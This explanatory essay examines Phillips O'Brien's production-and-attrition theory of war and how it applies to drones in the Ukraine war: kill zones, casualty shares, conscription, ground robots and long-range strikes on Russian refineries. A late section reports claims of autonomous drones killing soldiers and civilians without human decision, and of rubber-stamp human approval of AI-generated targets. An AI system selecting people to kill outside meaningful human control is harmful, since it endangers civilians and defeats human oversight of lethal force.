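# Phillips O'Brien on drones in the Ukraine war

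## O'Brien's theory of how wars are won, and the dispute over drones

Phillips Payson O'Brien is a historian of the Second World War and professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where he has taught since 2016. His main books are *How the War Was Won* (2015), on the Allied defeat of Germany and Japan, *The Strategists* (2024), on the leaders of that war, and *War and Power* (2025), on what makes states strong in wartime. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has become a widely read commentator on the fighting, writing in magazines such as *The Atlantic* and, above all, in his newsletter. O'Brien (2026) reported in *The Future Of This Substack* that by June 2026 the newsletter had 118,000 subscribers and each piece drew at least 80,000 readers. A growing number of the subscribers came from banks, foreign ministries and defence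 departments.

A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard, which a person steers from a distance or a computer guides. Both armies in Ukraine use them in very large numbers. Ukraine alone reportedly made and deployed 4 million in 2025, according to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), a paper by a former Ukrainian defence minister for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Some analysts see a revolution in warfare, while others see one more factor in a contest of production and attrition. Attrition means wearing down an enemy by destroying people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. O'Brien shares something with both views. He made his name by arguing that production and attrition decide wars, and that argument explains much of the one he has made since 2022, that drones are changing how armies fight.

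### How the War Was Won

O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) opens with the sentence "There were no decisive battles in World War II." He disputes the common view that the Red Army won the war in the great land battles of the Eastern Front. In a passage quoted in the *Times Higher Education* review, he traces that view to an assumption that "manpower in armies is the determining measure of national effort". He looks instead at what the factories made.

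By that measure, air and naval arms become more central to the war. In *World War II*, a review of the book, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2015) compared O'Brien's figures for these arms with similar Soviet ones. In 1943–44 they made up 83 per cent of Japan's weapons production, 74 per cent of America's and 65 per cent of Germany's, and in Britain they occupied 65 per cent of the munitions workforce. Only the Soviet Union, at 33 per cent, spent mainly on its ground forces.

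O'Brien then asks how much of this output the famous battles destroyed. Kursk, in the summer of 1943, was the largest tank battle of the war. *Your Book Review* (2024), an anonymous reader's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Germany lost about 350 armoured fighting vehicles in the battle's ten fiercest days and built more than 12,000 that year. At that rate, about 33 a day, German factories could replace those losses in about eleven days. In the two months around the battle, Germany lost 1,331 such vehicles on the whole Eastern Front, while its factories, at the same average rate, built about 2,000.

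The armour lost at Kursk was an even smaller share of all German arms production. The historian Alexander Fitzgerald-Black, in *#BookReview*, gives O'Brien's figure as 0.2 per cent of the 1943 total, and for El Alamein, the British victory in Egypt, as 0.1 per cent of the 1942 total. The 350 vehicles lost at Kursk were close to 3 per cent of the year's armour production but only 0.2 per cent of its arms production, which implies that armoured vehicles made up about 7 per cent of German arms output. (The estimate is rough, since many of the vehicles lost were older types.) Aircraft made up 40 per cent in May 1943. O'Brien judges a loss by how long it takes to replace, so he allows one near-exception to his rule about battles, Midway in June 1942, where Japan lost four aircraft carriers that it could not replace for years.

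O'Brien concludes that British and American air and sea power wore Germany and Japan down by destroying their equipment before it reached any front. He divides this destruction into three phases. "Pre-production" losses are weapons that could not be built because a ship carrying raw materials had been sunk or bombing had cut off fuel and metal. Production losses happen in the factory, and deployment losses happen on the way from the factory to the front.

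The accounting applies to either side. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer reports from the book that German submarines sank enough raw materials in 1942 and 1943 to deprive the United States of at least twice as many aircraft as it lost in combat with the German air force. On production losses, the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015) reports that a single air raid could destroy almost ten times as much output as Germany lost in tanks at Kursk and El Alamein combined. On deployment losses, O'Brien told the university that by 1944 one in four new German or Japanese aircraft never fired a shot. They crashed or broke down on delivery flights because pilots had too little training, fuel was short or workmanship was poor, and bombing and blockade caused much of this. Between November 1942 and June 1944, Japan's navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside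 combat and 2,754 in it, according to Group Captain John Alexander, who reviewed *How the War Was Won* for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*.

Bombing also made Germany misdirect its spending. According to Alexander's summary, from mid-1943 Germany had to strip the battlefield of fighter cover and put 60 per cent of its weapons production into aircraft and anti-aircraft arms. The V-2 rocket, which Hitler wanted mainly to hit back at Allied cities, cost as much as all the armoured vehicles Germany built between 1939 and 1945. A strategic air campaign is a sustained attack of this kind on the industry, fuel and transport behind an enemy's forces. O'Brien concludes that to win a war is to "stop your enemy from moving", because an army without fuel, spare parts or trained pilots has lost, wherever the front line is.

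Reviewers admired the research but disputed its conclusion. Harrison, who had written that Stalingrad was decisive, conceded that the 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns Germany lost there were not out of proportion to its yearly output. But Germany also lost 800,000 men, who are left out of a count of equipment. He added that factories and airfields have to be on territory that someone controls. Alexander made the same point about the Pacific, where American B-29 bombers could reach Japan only after the Mariana Islands had fallen. Nicholas Murray (2017), in the *Naval War College Review*, found the argument stronger for Japan than for Europe, where he thought it failed to link the damage to Germany's war economy with the presence of Soviet soldiers in Berlin.

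Harrison's alternative comes from economics. A government that uses its resources well shifts effort between planes, ships and infantry until the last unit of effort put into each brings the same return, and at that point no single arm can be credited with winning the war. These objections also apply to Ukraine, because the two sides are fighting over land and Ukraine has relied on drones partly because it is short of infantry.

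### Technology in *War and Power*

Ten years later, in *War and Power*, O'Brien extended the argument from one war to war in general. He attacks the idea of "great powers", states that ought to win because of their size. His usual example is the forecast in early 2022 that Russia would overrun Ukraine in days. He tells readers to think less about weapons than about "the economies and societies that produce them", and less about single battles than about the campaigns and alliances a state can sustain. He calls states that can do all this "Full Spectrum Powers".

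O'Brien is wary of claims for new technology. John Nash, in *Land Power Library*, a review for the Australian Army, points to his discussion of the early air-power theorists, who promised that the aeroplane had permanently changed war. The British politician Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Bombing did come to matter, but only after the Allies had spent an enormous sum and lost tens of thousands of lives making it work. According to Nash, O'Brien also concedes that battles are useful evidence because they show which parts of a force are working and which way a war is heading, though the first sentence of his 2015 book might seem to rule this out.

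### The kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers machines that do different jobs. A reconnaissance drone watches the battlefield and finds targets for other weapons. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using video from its camera, usually into a target. A long-range strike drone flies one way, for hundreds of kilometres or more, to hit a fixed target such as a refinery. Zagorodnyuk describes a newer class, the mid-strike drone, which strikes 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, where an army keeps its depots, headquarters and reserves. An interceptor drone attacks other drones.

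A naval drone is an unmanned boat or underwater craft, usually packed with explosives. Ukraine's Magura V5 carries 500 to 700 pounds of them, according to *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A ground robot is an unmanned land vehicle used for supply, evacuation or attack. By mid-2026 Ukraine's ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Where there are enough flying drones, they create a kill zone, a belt on both sides of the front where they can detect and hit almost anything that moves.

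### Revolution or evolution

Military thinkers reserve the phrase "revolution in military affairs" for the largest changes in warfare. Zagorodnyuk defines it as a structural shift in which new technology creates new ways of fighting, alters how states create and use military power, and forces lasting changes in their armed forces. The idea goes back to historians such as Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker, who described how firearms remade the armies and states of early modern Europe. Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s expected networks of sensors and precision weapons to have a similar effect, and thought that whoever built them first would gain a more than tenfold advantage. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment adopted the idea, and the Gulf War of 1991 became its prime example.

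Zagorodnyuk's test for a revolution is whether an army that keeps to the old methods can no longer compete, rather than merely becoming less efficient. New equipment alone does not qualify. Railways and the telegraph transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century, but in his view they left the basic logic of battle much as it was.

*Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, makes the fullest case against a drone revolution. It covers only the first eighteen months of the war, to August 2023. CNAS accepted that drones had transformed the battlefield, since cheap cameras overhead made it hard to mass troops or surprise anyone, but denied that they had given either side a decisive edge. Much of the technology was commercial, so the enemy could buy it too and any advantage was temporary. Ukrainians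 pioneered the FPV drone as a weapon, and by the summer of 2023 Russian troops were using FPV drones against Ukraine's counteroffensive.

The other half of the argument was that small drones carry small charges, so their effects stay local. FPV pilots disabled tanks more often than they destroyed them, leaving artillery or aircraft to finish the job, and no number of small drones could match a barrage of shells. Drones were most valuable for finding artillery targets. They were also no harder to shoot down than crewed aircraft. CNAS drew on the same history as O'Brien, remarking that the drone, like the bomber, "will not always get through". Armies could bear the losses because drones were cheap and quick to replace, an argument about production that O'Brien might have made himself. CNAS accepted that drones might yet revolutionise war if they became more autonomous and if armies connected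 them more widely with other weapons.

In April 2026, Zagorodnyuk described a different battlefield, shaped by a combination of trends. The first is what he calls "affordable precise mass". The precision weapons of the 1990s let an army fire fewer shots because each was accurate, but each shot was expensive. Accurate weapons are now cheap enough to use in large numbers. Defending against them can be expensive. When nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, NATO spent far more on intercepting them than the drones had cost.

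Control of the air has also split into layers. An air force may control the altitudes where jets fly and still leave its troops exposed to drones a few hundred metres up, so winning the air war no longer frees an army to move. On the ground, concentrations of troops draw fire before they reach the enemy, and Russian infantry now attack in groups of a few soldiers. Delta, a Ukrainian system, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture, which cuts the time between seeing a target and striking it to minutes or even seconds. Drone designs change within weeks, often in the workshops of the units that fly them. Zagorodnyuk thinks his test is met because these trends remove the conditions that the Western method of gaining air superiority, massing and breaking through depends on. He adds that the change is at an early stage, that it favours the defender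 for now, and that people rarely recognise such revolutions while living through them.

Some of the CNAS case is now out of date. Zagorodnyuk puts drone units at 20 per cent of Ukraine's force and credits them with more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. He gives no source for the figure, and he is an advocate, but if it is roughly right, artillery no longer dominates as it did in 2023. CNAS was waiting for two developments, networks and autonomy. The networks have largely arrived, but Zagorodnyuk himself calls fully autonomous weapons immature. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London in November 2026, likewise credits Ukraine's operational successes more to joining up systems and data than to artificial intelligence.

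The point that drone advances are soon copied and countered has held up better. In the same month RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* described how Russia's small jet-powered missiles had outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. Whether this counts against a revolution depends on what the word means. CNAS looked for an advantage that one side could keep, while Zagorodnyuk looks for a change in how everyone has to fight, which firearms brought about even though they spread to every army in Europe. Layton Mandle, writing for the US Army War College, objects instead that drones are a late stage of the information revolution that produced precision weapons. Zagorodnyuk accepts that drones came from that revolution but thinks their low price has changed the economics and tactics so much that the older doctrine no longer works.

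### Where O'Brien stands

O'Brien's view of weapons is close to Zagorodnyuk's, and he came to it early. In *The Great Debate Is Between The Wrong Choices*, he recalls arguing since before the 2022 invasion that large, manned weapons "were on their way out" because they were hard to defend, limited in what they could do and extremely expensive. He quotes his spring 2022 forecast that drones would stay in the air longer, escape detection better, kill more effectively and gain computing power. By April 2026, in *The USA Does Not Understand War*, he was writing of "modern, machine-defined war" and of cheaper systems destroying thousands of tanks.

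In June 2026 O'Brien listed the judgements on which he thought he had been more accurate than the press and other analysts. The list included his view that drones "were reshaping warfare", which he dated to May 2022. He chose the entries himself, and the list helped to sell the newsletter shortly before a price rise, though he also publishes a yearly column on his mistakes. His forecast from 2022 supports at least the entry on drones.

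He does not use the word "revolution" in the June list or the opening of the April piece, and in both he defends some very expensive weapons. He faults the United States for holding back Patriot air-defence missiles, ATACMS rockets and F-16 fighters, and he calls the F-16s and longer-range weapons vital to Ukraine's war effort. His enthusiasm for drones is also partly economic, which fits the 2015 book. A cheap weapon that destroys an expensive one shifts the balance of production, and a long-range weapon can hit equipment before the enemy gets to use it. This partly reconciles his enthusiasm with *War and Power*, in which he warns against judging weapons apart from the economies behind them. But the prediction that drones will process information faster and be harder to detect is about technology, and the air-power theorists of the 1930s made predictions of the same kind.

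### Three points of dispute

The parties disagree about whether drones can replace soldiers and armour, whether deep strikes matter more than battles, and whether a state without a fleet can win at sea.

O'Brien goes furthest on the first of these. He has argued that critics who focused on Ukraine's shortage of infantry misread the war, because Ukraine should be taking soldiers off the front line, and that drafting men aged 18 to 24 en masse could have led to Ukraine's defeat. When Ukrainian forces took a Russian position in April 2026 using only machines, he treated it as vindication. Zagorodnyuk is more careful, writing that other weapons remain necessary but that the balance among them has changed. A 2026 Hoover Institution essay accepts that cheap systems are destroying expensive ones but says it is too early to call the tank or the aircraft carrier obsolete. In 2024 CNAS saw FPV drones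 mainly as a way to extend the reach of ground forces.

The argument over deep strikes repeats the argument over *How the War Was Won*. O'Brien holds that Ukraine could use long-range and medium-range strikes together to "reverse the trajectory of the war". His test cases are the drone campaign against Russian refineries and Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases. CNAS granted in 2024 that Ukraine could not have hit targets deep inside Russia without drones. It was unsure what the strikes achieved, beyond perhaps drawing scarce air defences away from the front, and it noted that small drones cannot deliver the weight of explosive that bombers can. Murray's complaint about the Second World War applies here too, since someone has to show how burning refineries leave the Russian army unable to move.

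The air and sea power that O'Brien describes in 1943 consisted of the most expensive machines of the age, which only the richest states could afford in quantity. Ukraine has hardly any navy, yet CSIS credits its naval drones with decimating Russia's Black Sea Fleet. That is at least sea denial, which means that a state can stop an enemy from using an area of sea but cannot use it freely itself. The Allies needed more than that in the Atlantic because they had to get their own convoys across. A fuller Ukrainian victory at sea likewise depends on whether Ukraine's merchant ships can sail, as well as whether Russia's warships stay in port.

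## Small drones at the front: a new kind of land war or cheaper firepower

### The kill zone

Whether drones can replace soldiers and armour depends on how they have changed the ground between the two armies, where reconnaissance drones and FPV drones work in pairs. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, described a typical crew to ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, in autumn 2025. One member prepares the explosive and two fly and navigate the FPV drone. A fourth often flies a Mavic, a small Chinese camera drone, to find the target and guide the pilot to it, so the pilot doesn't have to search through the FPV drone's own camera. The crew can then attack the target themselves instead of passing it to artillery, which might need many shells to hit one man.

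With enough crews, any movement within range becomes dangerous. In February 2025 Ukraine brought together five of its best drone units as the "Drone Line", according to *Game of drones*, a study by the Warsaw think tank OSW. Their task was to eliminate all Russian activity in a belt 10 to 15 kilometres deep.

Russian drones impose similar conditions on Ukrainians. Lee, speaking from Kyiv on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* in May 2026, described infantry who spend at least three months, and in a few cases more than a year, in cellars or holes dug among trees. One man had to walk 18 kilometres to get out. Soldiers make such journeys in bad weather, when fewer drones fly. Large drones drop almost all the food and ammunition, and in many places only a ground robot can fetch the wounded.

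In *Episode 28* of their podcast *Ukraine Russia War Talk*, on 8 May 2025, O'Brien and Mykola Bielieskov discussed how drones had hampered movement and logistics, and how that affected the way Ukraine fights. In the kill zone, cheap drones stop the enemy from moving over the last few kilometres to the front. In O'Brien's account of the Second World War, Allied aircraft and ships did the same far behind the front.

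This favours the defender, because attackers have to move and defenders can stay hidden. Lee estimates that Ukraine holds the line with about five or six infantry per kilometre. Commanders often tell them to hold their fire until a Russian is within 20 or 30 metres, since a Mavic may be overhead and the Russians can usually destroy a position once they find it. The infantry's main job is to watch and call in drones. Russia has responded by sending soldiers forward one or two at a time to slip past them. Lee says the last real breakthrough by either side was Ukraine's surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region in 2024, where the defenders were poorly trained conscripts with few drones.

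Drones are only one cause of the stalemate. OSW points out that fortifications and minefields along the 1,200-kilometre front restrict Russian manoeuvre and force the troops to disperse into small groups, and drones are very effective against such groups.

### What the casualty figures measure

People who see a new kind of war in Ukraine often say that drones cause about 80 per cent of casualties. On a summer visit to the front, Lee asked more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders or their intelligence officers what the share was. The most common answer was 80 per cent, and answers ranged from 75 to 95. One brigade commander reckoned that artillery had caused 90 per cent in the summer of 2023. Official Ukrainian claims have since gone higher. The Irregular Warfare Center (2026), a US Defense Department body, reports that Ukraine's command claimed 35,351 Russian casualties for March 2026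 and attributed 96 per cent of them to drones.

These are one side's estimates, and Lee warns that brigade commanders do not see every casualty, such as those from rocket strikes. His larger reservation is that the share reflects how Russia attacks. Firing artillery at a single soldier makes no sense when an FPV drone will do. When North Korean troops attacked in larger groups in Kursk, Ukrainian artillery inflicted heavy casualties once it could fire freely, and the North Koreans switched from platoons to smaller squads. Artillery also destroys the tree lines where infantry hide, which helps create targets for drones. If NATO fought a large conventional war, Lee would expect artillery to be the main killer, at least at first.

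As firepower, though, the drones are cheap. The Irregular Warfare Center cites figures that a Ukrainian drone operator published for one sector in February 2026, which put targeting efficiency at 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for artillery and 50 to 60 per cent for FPV units. If efficiency means hits per shot, the gunners needed roughly 70 to 200 shells for each hit and the FPV crews about two drones. OSW estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy the target, though some of those may still hit it. Even at the 80 per cent failure rate, a crew would need about five drones for each target destroyed. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), so five could cost less than $2,000.

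Such prices allow mass production. According to OSW, Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024 and expected to build more than 4.5 million in 2025, over 2 million of them FPV drones. But a brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month and was flying only several hundred.

The supply also depends on China, which made 98 per cent of the lightest drones Ukraine imported in 2024. In O'Brien's terms, a Chinese embargo would cause a very large pre-production loss. OSW thinks a general export ban is unlikely, and that a ban on exports to Ukraine alone would have little effect because most of the goods arrive through third countries such as Poland.

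### Tanks

In his post of 16 April 2026, O'Brien accused American policy makers and analysts of insisting that tank-led assaults were the key to success while cheaper systems destroyed tanks in their thousands. The number is plausible. Lee reports that the Lasar Group, a Ukrainian National Guard unit with about 90 crews flying heavy bomber drones at night, claims to have damaged or destroyed 2,000 tanks. The Australian Army Research Centre credits small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of all damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

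A single tank can still be very hard to stop. Lee relates that in May 2025, Ukraine's 20th Mechanized Brigade faced two "turtle tanks", which have improvised shells to protect them from drones. The brigade used more than 60 FPV drones against them, but the first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded. The brigade's drone commander thought it would otherwise have reached the Ukrainian line. Sixty drones at $350 each cost $21,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a tank, so by O'Brien's accounting the exchange still favoured Ukraine. But troops under attack need to be sure that the tank won't reach them. In the fighting at Kursk, Javelin anti-tank missiles played a big part in repelling Russian armour.

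Both armies now keep tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front, and armoured assaults have become uncommon. O'Brien is right that the tank has lost its leading role in this war. That may not be true in other wars, because neither Russia nor Ukraine has the air superiority that an American armoured attack would rely on to suppress defenders, including drone crews.

### Jamming and the answers to it

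Pilots steer most FPV drones by radio, so the obvious defence is to jam the signal. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to three-quarters of both sides' drones in 2024. That summer Russia introduced drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them and have no radio link to jam. Their mass use from early 2025 helped Russia push Ukraine out of Kursk. By May 2026 a 50-kilometre spool of the cable cost about $2,500, up from about $300, according to the Kyiv Independent.

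Ukraine relied more on software. The pilot picks a target, and image recognition steers the drone over the last few hundred metres even if the link to the pilot fails. FPV drones began using this guidance on a large scale in 2025, according to Trench Art, a website that covers the war. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says it raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

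A more direct countermeasure is to attack the crews. Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, has hunted them well behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*.

Lee thinks Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in 2025 and Ukraine pulled ahead again in 2026, partly because Russian units lost access to Starlink satellite internet. Such advantages have been temporary, as CNAS expected. But neither army has been able to go back to fighting without drones, which meets Zagorodnyuk's test for a revolution.

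### The argument over conscription

In his April post, O'Brien most harshly criticizes the American advice that Ukraine draft men aged 18 to 24, which he calls "maybe the most catastrophic US error". He writes that American critics used the issue to disparage Ukraine's strategy and even to press the country to give up territory. Ukraine instead protected its young men and invested heavily in drones and ground robots.

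The officials had a serious case for putting manpower ahead of any single weapon. *White House Pressing Ukraine To Draft 18-Year-Olds for War* quotes President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who said in November 2024, as Russia advanced on several parts of the front, that no one weapon made the difference. "It's about manpower," he said. Sorace (2024) reports another official's argument from "the pure math" that Ukraine was not training enough soldiers to replace its losses while Russia's army grew, even though Ukraine had lowered its draft age from 27 to 25 that April.

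John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, called manpower Ukraine's most vital need and offered more American training if Ukraine filled its ranks, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Trump vs Ukraine*. GZERO Media's *Trump wants more Ukrainians drafted* reports that Mike Waltz, Trump's choice for national security adviser, said the incoming Trump team, like Biden's, wanted the draft age lowered to 18.

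The shortage was real and has lasted. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some have only 30 per cent. In May 2026 Lee called manpower Ukraine's biggest problem since the summer of 2023, and no brigade he had talked to thought it had enough infantry. But he also said Ukraine had been able to compensate with drones and the system it had built around them, which is close to O'Brien's claim. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches.

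However, drones save lives more reliably than they save labour. Lee reports that four drone teams support a Ukrainian assault group of four to eight infantry, so drone operators outnumber the infantry by two or three to one. Armies prefer young drone operators. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had tried to recruit students as pilots for that reason. Drafting younger men and investing in drones were therefore not strict alternatives, although O'Brien and the officials both argued as if they were.

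### The machine-only assault and the front in 2026

O'Brien cites the April 2026 assault by flying drones and ground robots alone as proof that Ukraine chose well. He writes that no Ukrainian soldier was at risk, while the Russians lost men, some of whom were filmed surrendering to the machines. The post includes a picture of three Russians with raised hands in front of a robot with a machine gun. He says only that it comes from "a surrender incident", which may or may not have been part of the same assault.

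Armed ground robots had already held front-line positions for 45 days late in 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, while operators controlled them from safe locations. As *Automating the Kill Chain* explains, people steer most of Ukraine's combat robots remotely, so a machine-only assault usually still has human operators working at a distance. Lee writes that the robot's camera shakes, the operator usually needs a drone overhead to see where the bullets land, and the signal often drops out. In autumn 2025 about 90 per cent of ground-robot missions were for supply. The April assault shows that machines can take a position, but not that they can do so routinely or hold the ground afterwards without infantry.

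Ukraine needed soldiers to make its larger gains that year. Korshak (2026), in *Blue Takes More Ground Than Red, Naval Naughtiness, Robot Stolen Valor*, describes how assault infantry cleared Russian positions in the south in February. They picked out isolated positions, cut them off with drones, waited for the occupants to grow cold and hungry, and then went in. They preferred bad weather, which kept Russian drones away.

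Korshak estimates that Ukraine took 200 to 220 square kilometres that month and lost 180 to 190, giving Russia its first net loss of territory since November 2023. He calls the difference a "rounding error" in a country of more than 600,000 square kilometres. He also says the figures are fuzzy, because "owning" a village may mean having a couple of men hidden in it.

Russia advanced again in the spring, but slowly. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia took 141 square kilometres in April, while Ukraine's defence minister claimed 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded, about 250 for each square kilometre. In September and October Russia lost more ground than it took. *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that on 1 November the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, judged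 that Russia had lost the initiative across the theatre.

Sources disagree on which side gained ground in November. Kostenko (2026) reports in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres, making November the fourth month of the year with a net Russian loss. In *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, Smart and Pfarrer (2026) cite an ISW figure of just under 20 square kilometres gained by Russia. By either count, the front barely moved. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run its course.

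O'Brien's judgment proved better than the officials'. Ukraine rejected their advice, and two years later Russia could hardly advance. Drones were one reason, but Ukraine had also reorganised its command, Russia had lost access to Starlink, and strikes behind the front were disrupting Russian supply routes.

The main effect of small drones has been to kill soldiers. The Kyiv Independent reported that by May 2026 Ukraine was killing or seriously wounding more Russians than the Kremlin could recruit, and Lee pointed out that Russian tactics depend on having many more men. Sullivan may have been right that the war was about manpower but wrong about whose shortage would matter most. That supports Harrison's objection that O'Brien's 2015 method left out the men.

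### Who controls the weapon

O'Brien has also made a broader argument, in which the type of weapon hardly matters. In *AI is starting to Rule the Battlefield*, an undated post from after the full-scale invasion, he calls the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to control weapons the war's most important technological development, more important than one system replacing another, as tanks replaced horses. He writes that AI is taking humans out of the decision to attack and may one day control almost all weapons. If so, the dispute over drones and tanks leaves out the larger change, since similar software could control either.

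He adds that war makes people abandon ethical limits they thought they could defend. Before 2022 the debate was about whether a machine should ever decide to attack. Critics warned that a system trained on biased or incomplete data would make bad choices, and the Pentagon promised to keep a human in every decision. O'Brien now finds that debate "quaint". He points out that landmines and cluster munitions were also controversial before the invasion, and both are now everywhere on the battlefield. But those weapons already worked, and war can remove scruples about an autonomous weapon much faster than it can make one reliable. He announced the post as the first of two parts, and most of it concerns the debate before the war, so the claim about the battlefield needs other evidence.

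In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published a study titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Because of jamming, the software that has spread most widely since then is the kind that guides a drone over its last few hundred metres, though Lee would not call it AI. "We're getting closer to autonomy at the end," O'Brien said in an interview for Frontline's *Putin is losing the ‘drone war’*, explaining that a drone could then carry on if the Russians broke the link to its pilot. That is a narrower claim than the one in his post, because a person has still chosen the target.

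Humans have given up the most control in air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a human approving each shot, according to The Cipher Brief, because people could die during a mass attack while it waited for approval. There is much less evidence of machines choosing which people to kill. A June 2026 report described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no such weapons.

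Ukrainian investigators make a similar claim about Russia. They believe that AI chose the final target of a small Russian drone that crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Neither claim is conclusive, because one comes from a drone maker and the other from Russia's enemy.

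The Cipher Brief concludes that full autonomy is still rare and that a person authorises or supervises most attacks. Its larger concern is whether that authorisation is meaningful. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for targets, can identify up to 12,000 a week, or one every 50 seconds, day and night. Humans must still validate each one before anyone fires, but exhausted analysts may approve targets they have no time to check. Much of what O'Brien predicts could then happen without any government dropping its rule that a human decides.

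## Long-range strikes on refineries and airbases

### Pokrovsk and the refineries

In August 2025, O'Brien thought the important events in the war were the strikes on Russia's oil refineries, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting near Pokrovsk. In the subtitle of *Weekend Update #148*, on 31 August, he wrote of Pokrovsk and the refineries that "One Of These Is Strategic, The Other Not." Much of the reporting that month was about Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region that had seemed about to fall for more than a year. A small Russian force had slipped through a thin part of the Ukrainian line nearby, and news outlets ran headlines announcing a breakthrough.

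O'Brien had explained his reasoning eleven days earlier to the economist Paul Krugman, who published the conversation as *Talking With Phillips O'Brien* (2025). He argued that no breakthrough was possible, because an army that cannot gather vehicles and supplies near the front cannot exploit a gap in the enemy's line. Wiping out the intruders would not matter much either. He put the force at two thousand men at most, and Russia was already losing about a thousand soldiers a day. He had made the same calculation about German tanks at Kursk. He told Krugman, "You'll change the battlefield if you change what gets to the battlefield."

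The contrast is less absolute than the subtitle suggests. In the same conversation, O'Brien said it would be a catastrophe for Ukraine to hand over the rest of the Donbas, because its fortified cities hold the Russians back. He thinks land matters, but that Russia was taking it too slowly, and with losses too heavy, for any one town to decide the war.

By 2026 O'Brien was comparing the strikes with the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan. *A Primer on the Difference Between Long and Medium/Mid Range Strike*, from 24 May, likens long-range strikes to strategic bombing because both are meant to limit an enemy's ability to create new military force. He included attacks on drone factories and their suppliers, as well as on refineries, in this comparison. His post of 18 May was titled "Has Putin Met His Marianas Moment?", after the islands that American forces had to capture before their bombers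 could reach Japan. Ukraine has not had to capture territory first, because its drones now reach the Urals from its own soil.

### The campaign of 2025

When O'Brien spoke to Krugman, he thought Ukraine's air war consisted of some very successful strikes followed by long pauses. Within three weeks he had changed his mind. In a post that Low (2025) reproduced in *Ukraine's Ups Attacks On Russian Oil*, he described a "sustained and well thought-out" campaign against refineries, pipelines and pumping stations that had run since early August.

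O'Brien was persuaded by repeat attacks such as those on the refinery at Ryazan, one of Russia's four largest. Drones struck it on 4 August, reportedly halving its capacity, and again a month later. Previously, he wrote, Ukraine's supporters would have celebrated the first attack and lost interest while the Russians repaired the damage. He cited an estimate in *The Economist* that about 20 per cent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action, up from just over 17 per cent in August, and added that 20 per cent "will not be enough".

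O'Brien also saw political effects. Drones had hit the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia, and both governments had moved from threats to something closer to pleading. Slovakia's leader, Robert Fico, met Zelensky and said his country was ready to support Ukraine's membership of the European Union.

Other counts support O'Brien's description. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1318*, the BBC's verification team found that Ukraine had hit 21 refineries between January and early October 2025, 48 per cent more than in all of 2024. Ukraine hit a record 14 in August alone. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war is more attacks* (2025) cites a Russian source who estimated that by late October drones had struck more than half of Russia's 38 major refineries at least twice.

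### How much refining Russia has lost

The campaign grew much larger in 2026. Missile Matters' *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* reports estimates that Ukraine launched over 7,000 long-range drones in March, possibly more than Russia did, but says such figures are hard to confirm. The law firm Steptoe, in *Ukraine’s Kinetic Sanctions Against Russian Energy Infrastructure Add New Pressure*, counts 194 hits on Russian energy targets in the first half of the year, eleven times the number a year before.

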